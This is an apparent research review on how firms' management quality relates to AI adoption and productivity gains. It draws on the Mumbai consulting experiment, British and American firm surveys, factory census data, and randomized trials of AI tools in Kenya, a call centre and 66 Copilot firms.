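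It is less clear whether the gap between the groups stayed the same. Bloom and colleagues report that it did. After adjusting for each plant's starting score, they found a gap of 20.6 points in 2011 and 19.7 in 2017. But the simple averages in the table show the gap shrinking from 20 points to 14, and the adjustment should explain only about three points of that difference. With so few plants, failing to detect a change is weak evidence that nothing changed. Both measures still show a sizeable gap in 2017.

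Plants were more likely to drop a practice when the plant manager had changed, when the directors were busy, or when few other firms used it. The first two factors suggest that much of the improvement depended on particular people. A new manager who had never seen daily defect meetings reduce wasted cloth had little reason to continue them, and a busy director might not notice when they stopped.

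The performance gains lasted better than the management practices did. Bloom and colleagues estimate that output per worker was 35 per cent higher in the treated firms than in the control group after eight years. They lacked the budget to collect detailed output records, so they imputed this figure and could not calculate TFP. The Innovation Growth Lab reports that the treated firms had cut their workforce by a quarter and had 26.7 per cent more looms per employee, a simpler measure that also suggests higher productivity.

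One common view, associated with Toyota, is that good practices build on each other after the consultants leave, because each makes the next easier to add. For example, a mill can't manage its yarn stocks scientifically until it records every yarn transaction. Another common view is that good management is hard to maintain and declines over time. Both happened in Mumbai. The treated firms dropped many of the practices, but they also hired more consultants of their own accord and improved their marketing, which the programme had not covered.

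The practices spread easily between plants with the same owner, but few spread from one firm to another. In the treatment firms' other plants, which received no consulting, the share of practices in place rose by 17.5 percentage points by August 2010, because executives copied what had worked. The control plants improved by less after a month of expert advice. By 2017 the treatment firms' other plants had nearly caught up with the plants that had received consulting.

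Better management did bring some growth, as the consulting had led to the opening of more plants within three years. But competition also failed to drive out the firms that had received only advice, all of which were still operating in 2017. The one firm that was closing had been in the treatment group. Its owner had died without a close male relative to take over, and his widow was selling the site for housing. There were too few companies to estimate an exit rate, but a productivity gain of about 17 per cent at some local rivals was evidently not enough to drive the others out in eight years.

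### Two historical programmes

Historical programmes could in principle cover far more firms over far longer periods, but the best-known study of one is no longer usable. Giorcelli (2019), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, examined a 1950s Marshall Plan scheme that took Italian managers on training visits to American companies and supplied other firms with advanced machines. According to the paper, an unexpected budget cut had confined the scheme to five provinces, so firms that had applied from other provinces could serve as a comparison. Giorcelli reported that firms that sent managers performed better for at least 15 years, while the benefit of new machines levelled off. The paper also described management and machines as complementary, meaning each made the other more valuable.

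The *American Economic Review* retracted the paper on 1 December 2026. In *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (2026), a comment published alongside the retraction, Cantoni found no evidence that the programme was limited to certain provinces and could not locate the records of the participating firms. Cantoni counted 360 participants, not the 1,275 in the paper, according to Il Post's *C'è un grosso caso di frode nel mondo accademico* (2026). The journal also hired a font specialist to examine ten images of documents that Giorcelli had supplied. The specialist found text from the digital era in nine of them, according to Daily Bruin's *Economics journal retracts UCLA professor's article, citing evidence authenticity issues* (2026). Giorcelli contests the retraction.

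The retraction removes two pieces of evidence from the argument about AI. Bloom and colleagues had cited an earlier version of the paper as evidence that management improvements last. The paper's claim about machines mattered even more, because it seemed to show that new technology benefits firms more when their managers have had training. That is close to the third link in the argument, which the Indian experiment did not test.

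Bianchi and Giorcelli (2022), in *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, studied all 11,575 firms that applied to Training Within Industry, an American government programme that trained managers at companies involved in war production between 1940 and 1945. As they explain in an earlier draft, *Not All Management Training Is Created Equal* (2019), they treat the allocation of instructors to firms as close to random, so they can compare otherwise similar firms. Trained firms' sales were 5.3 per cent higher in the first year, 21.7 per cent higher at the peak after eight years, and still 16 per cent higher after ten. Companies in the same supply chains also gained.

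A later comment, also titled *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, reproduced the main results. This supports the calculations but doesn't verify the historical records behind the data. Il Post reports that other economists have questioned more of Giorcelli's work since the retraction. These are allegations, and the wartime study has a second author and draws on different records. Even so, its figures deserve less weight than the Indian ones unless someone independently confirms the sources. If the figures are right, they suggest that training takes most of a decade to have its full effect.

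### Why the owners had not acted

Bloom and colleagues conclude that firms had not already made these changes, which appeared to pay for themselves within a year, mainly because they lacked information. Many firms did not know that the practices existed, or did not appreciate what difference they made. Many directors were also sceptical at first. The consultants won them over by trying the easiest changes to quality and inventory in one part of a factory. Once the results came in, the firms extended those changes and moved on to harder ones in operations and staffing.

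Information can't be the whole explanation, because managers in the control plants received a free, detailed report on their own factory from people who had spent a month there. They still typically did not introduce daily quality meetings, formal monitoring or clearly defined roles. In the treatment plants, where a consultant was there to help, daily review meetings were among the first practices to become common. Managers in the control plants seem to have lacked the attention or confidence to act on the report.

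Owners could ignore all this because little happened to those who did. In an earlier version of *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom and colleagues write that constraints on firms' entry and growth limited competition. One constraint was managerial time, since a family that wants a relative in charge of anything important can expand its firm only as far as the relatives can supervise, however well they run it. This leaves customers of badly managed mills with fewer alternatives.

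AI could remove simple ignorance almost for free. The owner of a weaving mill can ask a chatbot why so much cloth comes out faulty and get a competent explanation of how to track defects. But the control plants received better help than this and had gained only four percentage points by 2017, so an AI system that only gives advice might do no better.

Disbelief is harder to remove, because the directors in Mumbai were persuaded by seeing results in their own factories. An AI system might persuade owners sooner by using a plant's records to estimate how much its defects cost. Somebody would first have to digitize the paper records, and the owner would still have to believe the estimate.

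AI could matter more if it saved managers' time. Software that logs breakdowns and flags the worst looms each morning would remain in place when a plant manager left, so it could slow the decay that followed changes of manager in Mumbai. It might also let a family supervise more plants without trusting an outsider, and so allow the better firms to grow. This is speculation. The software would help little if nobody stopped the looms and fixed them, or if the owner faced no serious rival and was content with his profits.

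### How fast management could improve

The Mumbai firms had free expert help on site, but still took about a year to go from using a quarter of the practices to using just over 60 per cent. The consultants spent much of that time gaining the directors' confidence. Personal relationships mattered so much that the researchers delayed the 2017 study until the same senior consultants were available.

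Skilled advisers are also scarce. If each plant needs one consultant for five months, a consultant can help about two plants a year, and improving 10,000 plants in one year would take more than 4,000 consultants. AI could ease this shortage if it did the consultants' work in the factory as well as writing their reports.

Human advisers can save money by doing less, but the results may not last. Bloom and colleagues cite studies by Karlan and colleagues (2015) and Higuchi and colleagues (2016) of lighter consulting in smaller firms, which gradually dropped the new practices over the next three years. Bloom and colleagues also cite a trial in Mexico by Bruhn and colleagues (2017) as causal evidence that better management improves performance, so the evidence for the second link comes from Mexico as well as India.

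Copying good practices between a company's own plants is the cheapest way to improve management in this evidence. But a firm with a single, badly run plant can't do this, and it may learn little from neighbouring firms.

All these speeds come from manufacturing, and the most reliable ones come from a single industry near Mumbai. The firms there initially used only about a quarter of the practices, so they had more room for easy gains than a typical American company. The consultants also knew what to recommend, because factories elsewhere had used the same methods for decades. No comparable set of methods exists yet for reorganising a company around AI, which would make reorganisation slower than it was in Mumbai. But a family firm that barely looks at its records can easily overlook a 17 per cent gain, and owners might respond sooner if AI gave their rivals a much larger one.

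## Surveys and business records of firms that use AI

The experiments in Mumbai didn't involve AI, so they can't test whether poorly managed firms gain less from it. Surveys that ask the same firms about management and AI address that question more directly. They give fairly good evidence that better-managed firms are more likely to use AI, but much weaker evidence that those firms gain more from it.

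### British firms before and after ChatGPT

Britain's Management and Expectations Survey resembles the American MOPS. It covers firms with at least ten employees outside farming, finance and the public sector, and scores them from zero to one on how they deal with problems, track performance, set targets and manage staff. The wave that began in late 2023 was the first to include a question about whether firms used AI. In *More than just plug and play*, Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) linked the answers to the same firms' management scores from 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. Using earlier scores matters because AI that reports on performance could itself raise a firm's score.

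In a sample of 1,292 firms, a firm at the top of the management scale would be 26 percentage points more likely to use AI than one at the bottom, after adjusting for size, age, industry, region and productivity. Real firms seldom differ that much. A difference of one standard deviation, or 0.163 on the scale, goes with about 4 points more AI use. Roughly a third of the firms used AI, so a firm with management one standard deviation better than a typical firm's would have about a 36 per cent chance of using it, compared with 32 per cent for the typical firm.

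Performance indicators and targets had the strongest links to AI use. Scoring one standard deviation higher on either is associated with about 4 points more AI use. The estimates for continuous improvement and employment practices are both below 2 points, and neither is clearly different from zero. The researchers had expected continuous improvement to help firms learn from pilot projects. Indicators may matter more because a firm that already tracks late deliveries can tell whether an AI system reduces them. Coyle and colleagues also suggest that firms that monitor their workers closely may want to use AI to monitor them even more closely.

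A firm's management score is a weak predictor of whether it uses AI. Users of AI averaged 0.610 and non-users 0.586, so a randomly chosen user would outscore a randomly chosen non-user only about 54 times in 100. The statistical model, which also includes size and industry, explains just 2.4 per cent of the variation in AI use. Among firms with similar management scores, the more productive ones were no more likely to use AI, which is another reason not to treat low productivity as a sign that a firm can't adopt AI.

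Coyle and colleagues also leave most of the firms that answered out of their main comparison. Half said that AI was not applicable to their business, and others had only tested it or didn't know. The exclusion keeps a firm with no use for AI from counting as one that failed to adopt it. But a manager who has never looked for a use may well answer "not applicable" too, so dropping those firms could remove some of the worst-managed ones.

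This choice matters a lot for the study's boldest claim, that structured management predicts the use of AI in a way that it doesn't predict the use of older technologies. The table shows how many percentage points higher use is when the management score is one standard deviation higher, under both treatments.

| Technology | Only firms that call it applicable | Counting "not applicable" as non-use |
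|---|---|---|
| AI | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Cloud computing | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| Specialised software | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| Specialised equipment | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| Robotics | −0.3 | 1.1 |

AI stands out in the first column, but management could explain little about three of the other technologies because most firms that called them applicable already used them. The share was about 93 per cent for cloud computing and specialised software, and 89 per cent for specialised equipment. Robotics is a fairer comparison, because only 40 per cent of the firms that could use robots did so, and management made no visible difference to whether they did. AI does not stand out in the second column. Good management seems to be linked to the use of information technology in general, and less strongly to the use of machines. AI was also the newest of the five technologies in 2023, and its link with management may weaken as vendors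 make it easier to install.

The Office for National Statistics, or ONS, analysed the same survey in *Management Practices and the Adoption of Technology and Artificial Intelligence in UK Firms* (2025), weighting the sample to resemble British business as a whole. Nine per cent of firms used AI in 2023. The share was 2 per cent among firms in the lowest tenth of management scores and 20 per cent among those in the highest, but size, industry, age and region account for part of that difference. For an otherwise average firm, predicted use is 2 per cent at the 10th percentile of management, 8 per cent at the median and 10 per cent at the 90th. Predicted use therefore differs more between badly managed firms and the median than between the median and very well-managed firms.

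Badly managed firms also named fewer obstacles. Among all firms, the most common obstacle was finding a use for AI, named by 39 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for cost and 16 per cent for skills. Only 12 per cent of firms in the lowest tenth of management scores mentioned a lack of skills, against 21 per cent in the highest tenth. The badly managed firms had probably not got far enough with AI to notice the problem, since their staff are unlikely to have known more about it. Managers of badly run factories similarly tend to rate their own management highly.

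Well-managed firms were also more likely to carry out their plans to adopt AI. Of the firms that intended in 2023 to adopt it, 48 per cent of those in the top tenth of management scores had done so in 2024, against 31 per cent of those with median scores and 17 per cent of those in the second-lowest tenth. These figures come from a smaller, unweighted sample that over-represents well-managed firms. They are also in some tension with an estimate in the appendix to *More than just plug and play*, which shows no clear difference in management scores between firms that used AI and firms that had only tested it. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate advantage for well-managed firms, but good management may lead firms to try AI without making the trial more likely to succeed.

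### What workers report in seven countries

In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers instead of firms. The surveys covered the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands, first in mid-2025 and again in January and February 2026. In the second round, 43 per cent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32 per cent of European workers. The European figures ranged from 26 per cent in Italy to 36 per cent in Britain.

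In the 2026 survey, workers said how far they agreed that their employer rewards individual performance, promotes people on performance rather than length of service, and acts when someone consistently works poorly. A score one standard deviation higher on the resulting management index goes with 9.6 percentage points more AI use, more than twice the British figure for firms. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts workers and the other counts firms, and the management questions differ.

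About 55 per cent of the gap between the United States and Europe reflects differences in workers' education, age and sex, their occupations and industries, and the size of their workplaces. Almost all of the rest disappears once Bick and colleagues account for whether the employer encourages workers to use AI. Among workers whose employer provided neither training nor AI tools, 47 per cent used AI if the employer encouraged it and 10 per cent if it did not. Among those given tools but no encouragement or training, 21 per cent used AI. Neither training nor the management index made a difference after accounting for encouragement and tools. If well-managed firms do cause more AI use, they seem to do it by encouraging workers to use AI and paying for the tools, not by offering bonuses and waiting for workers to find AI themselves.

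The same worker reports on management, encouragement and AI use. Someone who likes their employer may answer all three favorably, and someone who uses AI every day is more likely to remember an email recommending it. Encouragement also depends on the work. An accountant is more likely than a roofer to be encouraged to use a chatbot, and broad categories of occupation only partly capture such differences. If encouragement does increase AI use, that would be good news for laggard firms, because encouragement costs almost nothing and a chief executive can start it quickly.

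Comparing countries avoids the problem of one person answering every question. Across eight European countries, the correlation between firms' use of AI and average scores in the World Management Survey is 0.81. Those scores come from interviews with factory managers in 2013 and 2014, long before current AI technology. But eight countries is a very small sample, and most of the countries with good scores are rich. Rich countries have tended to adopt new technologies earlier for many reasons.

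The share of firms in the European Union that use AI stayed near 8 per cent from 2021 to 2023, then rose to 14 per cent in 2024 and 20 per cent in 2025. The countries that started ahead gained the most, so the gaps between countries have widened. This could mean that some countries will remain behind, or that every country is following the same S-curve from a different starting date. In the second case, the gap between an early and a late country would grow while the early one is in the steep part of the curve, and close once the early one levels off.

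### Why surveys disagree about how many firms use AI

Published estimates of AI use in the same country can differ by a factor of ten. The American estimates below all come from a period of just over a year.

| Measure of AI use in the United States | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI to produce goods or services | early 2025 | 7% |
| Firms that use AI in any business function | November 2025 | 17% |
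| Firms that use any of a list of AI technologies, projected from European data | early 2025 | 34% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | early 2026 | 43% |
| Firms that use AI according to senior executives, each firm counted equally | late 2025 | 69% |
| The same executives' firms, weighted by employment | late 2025 | 78% |

The two lowest figures come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Until November 2025, it asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", so a haulage firm whose office staff used AI for invoices and advertising could truthfully answer no. In the European Union's survey, five times as many firms use AI for some purpose as use it for production. Bick and colleagues used that relationship to estimate that about 34 per cent of American firms would have reported some use of AI on the European questionnaire in early 2025.

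When the Census Bureau broadened its question to any business function, the result was 17 per cent, half the projected figure. The form of the question probably explains some of the difference. The Census Bureau asks one general question about the previous two weeks, while the European survey lists eight technologies, such as speech and image recognition, and a manager may recognise one of them without thinking of it as AI.

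*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figures, from a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. On average across the four countries, 69 per cent of firms used AI. In Germany the executives reported 65 per cent, while the European survey had found 26 per cent about a year earlier, in early 2025. Growth over the year can't explain all of the difference. Executives may know more about their companies than whoever fills in the Census Bureau's form, but the European survey goes to the people in charge of information technology, who should also know whether their firms use AI.

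Bick and colleagues suggest two other reasons. First, about 30 per cent of the firms in the American part of the executive survey have at least 100 employees, against 2 per cent of all American firms. Second, the survey asks executives about their own use of AI before their company's, and someone who has just described using a chatbot may find it hard to say that the firm doesn't use AI. Weighting American firms by employment, instead of equally, has a smaller effect, raising the figure from 69 to 78 per cent.

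If AI raises output by a proportion *g* on work that accounts for a share *s* of the economy, total national output rises by about *s* × *g*. None of these percentages measures *s*. Weighting by employment allows for the size of firms but still counts all of a car maker's workers if one department uses AI. The share of working hours that people spend with AI is closer to *s*, and it is far lower. In early 2026 it was 5.2 per cent in the United States, about half that in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands, and less than a third of the American figure in Germany, France and Italy. Weighting those hours by the value of the work would be better still. Even this measure misses AI that runs without anyone using it, such as a system that assigns lorries overnight, so it will become less useful as AI systems do more on their own.

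By this measure, the economy had barely begun to use AI even though most executives said their firms had adopted it. A forecaster who starts from 78 per cent will think that diffusion is nearly over and has had little effect, while one who starts from 5 per cent will think that it has hardly begun and will not be surprised by the lack of a large effect.

### The productivity J-curve in American factories

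The dip in the J-curve can come from the gap in the accounts that made Cedar look worse while it redesigned dispatch, or from a real, temporary fall in output. For example, a factory might install software that learns the best settings for a production line by trying different ones. Some of these will be worse than the old settings, so the line produces less until the software has learned. If one stage of production then speeds up, half-finished goods pile up before the next. Cautious managers may also keep the old process running as a backup and have to pay for both. Firms that survive this period see the gains later.

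In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in Census Bureau records. In 2021 they added questions about AI to the MOPS survey of factories, covering functions such as quality control and maintenance and technologies such as machine vision. About 23 per cent of plants used some form of AI. A second dataset follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms and records whether they used AI in 2017. Both datasets predate large language models, so they cover AI built into production to predict and classify. Installing such a system takes more work than giving office workers a chatbot.

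Plants that used more AI in 2021 had higher value added, but this advantage disappeared when McElheran and colleagues adjusted for size and industry. After they also adjusted for equipment, management and other technology, plants with one standard deviation more AI had 1.33 per cent lower total factor productivity (TFP). Large plants with plenty of capital adopt AI more often, so the unadjusted difference reflects advantages they already had. In the second set of data, firms that had adopted AI by 2017 also did worse than they had in 2012, by about 2 per cent per standard deviation.

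A third estimate is far larger, a 44 per cent fall in TFP. It relies on an instrumental variable, something that affects whether plants use AI but should not affect their productivity in any other way. The variable is whether the plant manager named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. Plants whose managers did not name it used slightly more AI and were slightly less productive. If AI is the only reason for the difference in productivity, dividing that difference by the difference in AI use gives the effect of AI.

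Dividing by a small number magnifies any mistake. A manager who sees no lack of expertise might be overconfident, and if overconfident managers run their plants a few per cent less well for other reasons, the method would attribute a loss many times that size to AI. McElheran and colleagues tested for this in small workshops that make goods to order and in firms with a single plant, two groups where expertise did not lead to more AI use. They found no clear difference in productivity, which is reassuring but does not settle the question. Even if the estimate is right, it applies only to marginal adopters, the roughly 3 per cent of plants that used AI because they happened to have the expertise. These plants had digitised less than average and were less likely to share a site with the head office. The 44 per cent figure should therefore not be applied to firms that adopt AI because they have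 a good use for it.

The same method gives some evidence that the losses were real and not just a matter of accounting. AI led plants to hold more half-finished goods, buy more industrial robots and employ fewer people. The method also suggests that the same firm's other plants, which didn't use AI, became much more productive. If so, the firm as a whole lost less than the plant that adopted AI first, and might even have gained.

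Firms that used AI in 2017 and were still operating in 2021 later grew faster than others in sales, employment and output per worker. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use went with about 2 per cent more growth in output per worker over the four years. The comparison leaves out firms that closed, so it exaggerates how well early adopters did if the dip drove some of them out of business. It also can't show when the losses turned into gains, because the surveys didn't record the year each firm adopted AI.

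Losses were largest at plants at least 25 years old, where AI seems to have displaced the structured practices that had made them productive. Fewer workers reviewed the performance indicators, and fewer knew the production targets. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use lowered a plant's management score by 0.83 standard deviations. McElheran and colleagues combined this with the known link between management and productivity and concluded that the abandoned practices account for about half of the old plants' losses. They reached that share by comparing a loss of 32 per cent with the total loss of 68 per cent, but percentage losses this large can't simply be added together. In logarithms, which can be added, the share is about a third. Both estimates depend on the instrumental variable.

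These results complicate the idea that well-managed firms gain more from AI. A factory where workers write problems on a whiteboard and discuss them every morning has a high management score, but it may lose this practice when software takes over the job. A well-managed firm can therefore become badly managed as it adopts AI. Careful owners could presumably keep the morning meeting, and managers who understood its value would do so.

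AI use also varied with the kind of management. Plants that monitored production closely used more AI, which agrees with the British finding on indicators and targets. But plants that tied pay to targets, promoted people on performance and quickly moved or dismissed poor performers used less. Bick and colleagues found that workers who reported almost exactly these practices used more AI. The plant study covers machine vision and maintenance software in factories in 2021, while Bick and colleagues' study covers mostly chatbots in all kinds of work in 2026. The practices that help a firm to use AI may depend on the type of AI, so it isn't safe to assume in a forecast that a link found with one generation of systems will hold for the next.

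### Effects reported since ChatGPT

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues from November 2025 to January 2026, 89 per cent of executives said AI had not changed their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90 per cent said it had not changed employment. The executives themselves used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week.

The executives expected larger effects over the next three years, with productivity rising by 1.4 per cent, output rising by 0.8 per cent and jobs falling by 0.7 per cent. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25 per cent. A gain of 1.4 per cent over three years is noticeable for economies that have grown slowly, but it is less than half a per cent a year, far below the growth of about 19 per cent a year that even a slow economic takeoff would involve. Executives know their own firms well but have no special knowledge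 of how fast AI will improve. The survey also covers only existing firms, so its forecasts leave out whatever AI-native firms might produce and any business they might take from existing ones.

Workers report some time savings that their bosses don't see. Bick and colleagues asked people who had used AI in the past week how much longer the same work would have taken without it. In the United States, 37 per cent of workers had used it that week, and they reported saving 6.1 per cent of their hours, which averages to about 2.3 per cent across all workers. In the European countries, the average ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 per cent.

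Both accounts can be true. A gain of 2 per cent spread over a couple of years is hard to notice in a firm whose sales move by more than that in an ordinary quarter. The saved time may also not turn into output, because the next step in the work may be no faster or people may go home on time. Managers are responsible for turning saved hours into more work, or the same work with fewer people, so good management probably matters most here, though neither survey measured it.

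Danish evidence also suggests that little had changed by 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), cited by Yotzov and colleagues, estimated that AI chatbots had close to zero effect on earnings and employment, both for individual workers and for whole workplaces. These estimates don't depend on anyone's impression of whether AI helped. However, they don't measure productivity directly, since output could rise while pay and employment stayed the same.

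Industry statistics look more favourable. Across 29 European countries, industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher had 2 to 5 points more productivity growth over periods that ended in 2024. The same industries had no such advantage between 2015 and 2019. In American data up to the third quarter of 2025, industries where the share of workers using AI was 10 points higher had 3.7 points more productivity growth since 2019, relative to each industry's earlier trend.

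If workers are right about how much time they save, the American figure is too large to be the effect of AI alone. If another tenth of an industry's workers each saved 6 per cent of their hours, the industry would save 0.6 per cent of its hours, about a sixth of the growth associated with that increase in AI use. The rest would have to come from benefits that people don't count as time saved, or from other differences between industries. Software and consulting, for example, adopted AI early and were also well placed to gain from remote work after 2019. Bick and colleagues say they have not shown cause and effect.

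All of these surveys cover firms' use of AI up to the start of 2026, and the systems on sale have improved a good deal since. A firm that saw no benefit from a chatbot in 2025 might benefit from an agent that does whole tasks, or it might find the agent harder to fit into its work.

### Good firms choosing AI, or AI helping good firms

Better-managed firms may benefit more from AI because they are more likely to use it, which economists call selection, or because they gain more from using it. The surveys mostly show that better-managed firms are more likely to use AI. A small calculation with the British figures shows why a difference in gains would matter more.

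A difference in AI use of the size that Coyle and colleagues found would slow the economy only slightly. A large drag would require badly managed firms to gain less from AI when they use it. Among hauliers, about 36 in 100 firms with management one standard deviation above the average use AI, compared with 28 in 100 of those one standard deviation below. If AI raised output by 5 per cent wherever it was used, the average gain would be 1.8 per cent in the well-managed group and 1.4 per cent in the badly managed group, a gap of 0.4 percentage points. If AI instead raised output by only 1 per cent in the badly managed firms that use it, that group's average gain would fall to 0.3 per cent, a sixth of the well-managed group's.

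Coyle and colleagues acknowledge that they know which firms adopt AI but not how effectively those firms use it. The ONS found that in 2023, firms using at least one of the five technologies had 19 per cent higher turnover per worker than firms using none, after adjusting for management and other characteristics. AI on its own had no statistically significant link with turnover per worker. The best-managed quarter of firms had 43 per cent higher turnover per worker than the worst-managed quarter. Allowing for all five technologies reduced this only to 38 per cent, so differences in adoption explained only a small part of the gap.

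Testing whether well-managed firms gain more from AI requires comparing well-managed and badly managed firms, both with and without AI. If AI users outperform non-users by more among the well-managed firms, that is consistent with AI helping those firms more, but it doesn't prove it, because the badly managed firms that adopt AI are unusual. They might have an especially good use for it, in which case the comparison would hide the benefits of good management, or they might have bought it on a whim, in which case it would exaggerate them. Earlier studies found that well-managed firms got more out of computers and software, but only assigning AI to firms at random removes the bias from firms choosing whether to adopt it.

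Differences in use give a rough idea of how long badly managed firms might take to catch up. Between the two rounds of the survey by Bick and colleagues, the share of American workers who used AI rose by 3.6 percentage points in about eight months. At that pace, the 9.6-point gap associated with one standard deviation of management would take a little under two years to close, which would be a significant delay in an economy that doubled in four years. This estimate probably overstates the delay that management itself causes, since some of the gap must reflect other differences among the firms and respondents. But it covers only the time until people start using AI, and a firm may not change how it works until years later.

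## Experiments that gave AI to managers and companies

When researchers assign AI to people or firms at random, good managers can't skew the results by choosing to use it more often, which is the problem that made the surveys inconclusive. Few such trials exist, and their results at first appear to conflict. AI helped the weakest workers most in a call centre, but among small businesses in Kenya it seems to have helped the stronger owners and harmed the weaker ones.

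### An AI adviser for small businesses in Kenya

In 2023, Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses through Facebook advertisements for *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024). The businesses included fast-food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Average profit was about 19,500 shillings a month, or roughly $120.

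A random half of the owners could ask an adviser questions over WhatsApp. The adviser ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. It was instructed to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions for a business with little money, and owners could type a number to read more about one of them. The researchers warned owners that some of the advice might be wrong. The other half received links to ordinary business guides so that both groups got some help, but hardly anyone seems to have acted on the guides.

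Four surveys over the next two months asked about revenue and profit. The average effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Owners with the AI made 25,987 shillings a month and owners without it made 25,699. But the researchers had announced in advance that they would also compare owners who started above and below the median performance. According to the journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the AI reduced weaker performers' results by nearly 10 per cent and may have improved stronger performers' results by over 15 per cent. The evidence for the loss is stronger. After a correction for the number of tests, a loss that large would occur about 2 per cent of the time if the AI had no effect, compared with 9 per cent for the gain.

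Suppose a weaker owner earns 10,000 shillings a month and a stronger one earns 30,000. With these effects they would earn 9,000 and 34,500, so the stronger owner would earn almost four times as much as the weaker one instead of three times. Their combined profit would rise by 9 per cent, because the stronger owner's business is larger. AI can therefore both widen the gap between firms and raise total output, although this trial's results were too noisy to establish that the total rose.

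Weaker and stronger performers used the AI adviser in similar ways but carried out different suggestions. The chat records show that about nine in ten owners in both groups used it. The median weaker owner sent nine messages and the median stronger owner eight, and the answers they received were about equally long. A statistical model trained on the wording of their questions did no better than chance at identifying which group an owner belonged to. Otis and colleagues also asked all the owners to describe recent changes to their business. Among weaker performers, 53 per cent of those with the AI mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with 41 per cent of those without it. Stronger performers with the AI mentioned these no more often than those without it, but described more specific changes, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or finding another source of power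 for blackouts.

Cutting prices can plausibly lose a business money, because a kiosk that lowers its prices by 10 per cent has to sell 11 per cent more to keep the same revenue, and it has to pay for the extra stock. But discounts and advertising can't be bad for every business, because 55 per cent of the stronger performers without the AI also mentioned them, a larger share than among the weaker ones. The harm presumably came from using them in the wrong business or at the wrong time. The researchers looked for this explanation after seeing the results, so it is less secure than the results themselves.

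This trial is the most direct experimental evidence that AI helps weaker firms less, but it grouped owners by their earlier profits and revenue, which depend on much besides management. The AI adviser did not clearly change management practices in either group. The stronger performers seem to have used it more as a source of good ideas than as a substitute for a consultant who sets up routines.

### Why the weakest workers gained in a call centre

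Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company whose AI assistant suggested replies during customer chats. The company introduced the assistant in stages, so they could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. Productivity, measured as problems resolved per hour, rose by 15 per cent on average and by about 36 per cent among the least skilled agents, with little change among the most experienced, according to a summary in *Position* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026). *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on AI in software companies, notes that the suggestions led less skilled agents to write more like skilled ones. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which reports a newer experiment in Alibaba's customer service, suggests that AI can even disrupt the work of the best agents.

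Call-centre agents did not have to make most of the decisions that the Kenyan owners faced. Managers had picked the tool and the task, customers supplied the questions, and an agent usually found out within minutes whether a reply had worked. The Kenyan owners had to decide what to ask, choose from about two dozen suggestions and wait weeks to see the effect on profits. The AI could make up for a lack of skill at a well-defined task, but owners still had to judge which tasks were worth doing.

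Judgment matters even in well-defined tasks if the AI is bad at them. Cho and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) in which management consultants who used AI on a problem beyond its abilities were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer.

AI can narrow the gap between workers within a company and still widen the gap between companies. Suppose Cedar and Birch, the two hauliers, each have one clerk who answers five customer queries an hour and another who answers ten. Cedar installs an assistant that makes the slower clerk 36 per cent faster and does nothing for the other. Its clerks now answer 6.8 and 10 queries an hour, so the gap between them is smaller and the company's total rises by 12 per cent, from 15 to 16.8. Birch buys the same assistant but never connects it to its delivery records, so its clerks stop using it and still answer 15 queries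 an hour between them.

AI could also help Birch catch up. If Birch is behind because both its clerks are slow, and it gets the assistant working, it gains 36 per cent while a company with two fast clerks gains nothing. The call-centre result is therefore encouraging for firms with unskilled workers and competent managers. It is much weaker evidence about firms with poor managers, because a single employer ran the whole rollout.

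A company's own records can matter too. Castellacci reports that coding errors at KPMG fell by half once the SAP assistant could draw on the firm's archive.

### The same assistant in 66 companies

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested the same AI tool at 66 large firms. Between September 2023 and October 2024, the firms gave Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for email, documents and meetings, to a random half of 7,137 office workers. The two lead researchers, and probably one of the other two, work at Microsoft, whose marketing team recruited the firms, but the data come from software logs rather than opinions of the product.

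Workers with access used Copilot in 41 per cent of weeks on average, but firm averages ranged from 6.3 to 75 per cent. Chance can't explain that range, because with about 54 workers per firm receiving the tool, it would typically move a firm's average by only about four percentage points. A worker's firm explains 26 per cent of the variation in use, compared with 12 per cent for the worker's earlier habits with email, meetings and documents, and about 5 per cent for the industry.

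Dillon and colleagues suggest that training or managerial practices may explain the differences between firms, but they measured neither. The trial assigned Copilot at random to workers within each firm, so the differences between firms are no better as evidence about management than those in a survey. Use of the same tool still varied widely, even among large companies that had volunteered to try it early, and it probably varies more across all companies.

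Access to Copilot cut the time a worker spent on email by 1.3 hours a week. Workers who used it in at least half the weeks because they had been given access cut their email time by 3.6 hours a week, or 31 per cent. If savings rise in proportion to use, the average worker with access saved about 0.2 hours a week in the firm that used Copilot least and 2.4 hours in the firm that used it most. Even 2.4 hours is only about 6 per cent of a 40-hour week.

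The time workers spent in meetings and the number of documents they completed did not change. Dillon and colleagues think this is because anyone can change how they read email, but shortening a meeting requires other people to agree. Workers whose close colleagues also had Copilot behaved much the same as the rest, which might mean that such changes have to come from the top of the firm. But even in the group with the most access, only 37 per cent of close colleagues had it, so the trial couldn't test what happens when a whole team has Copilot.

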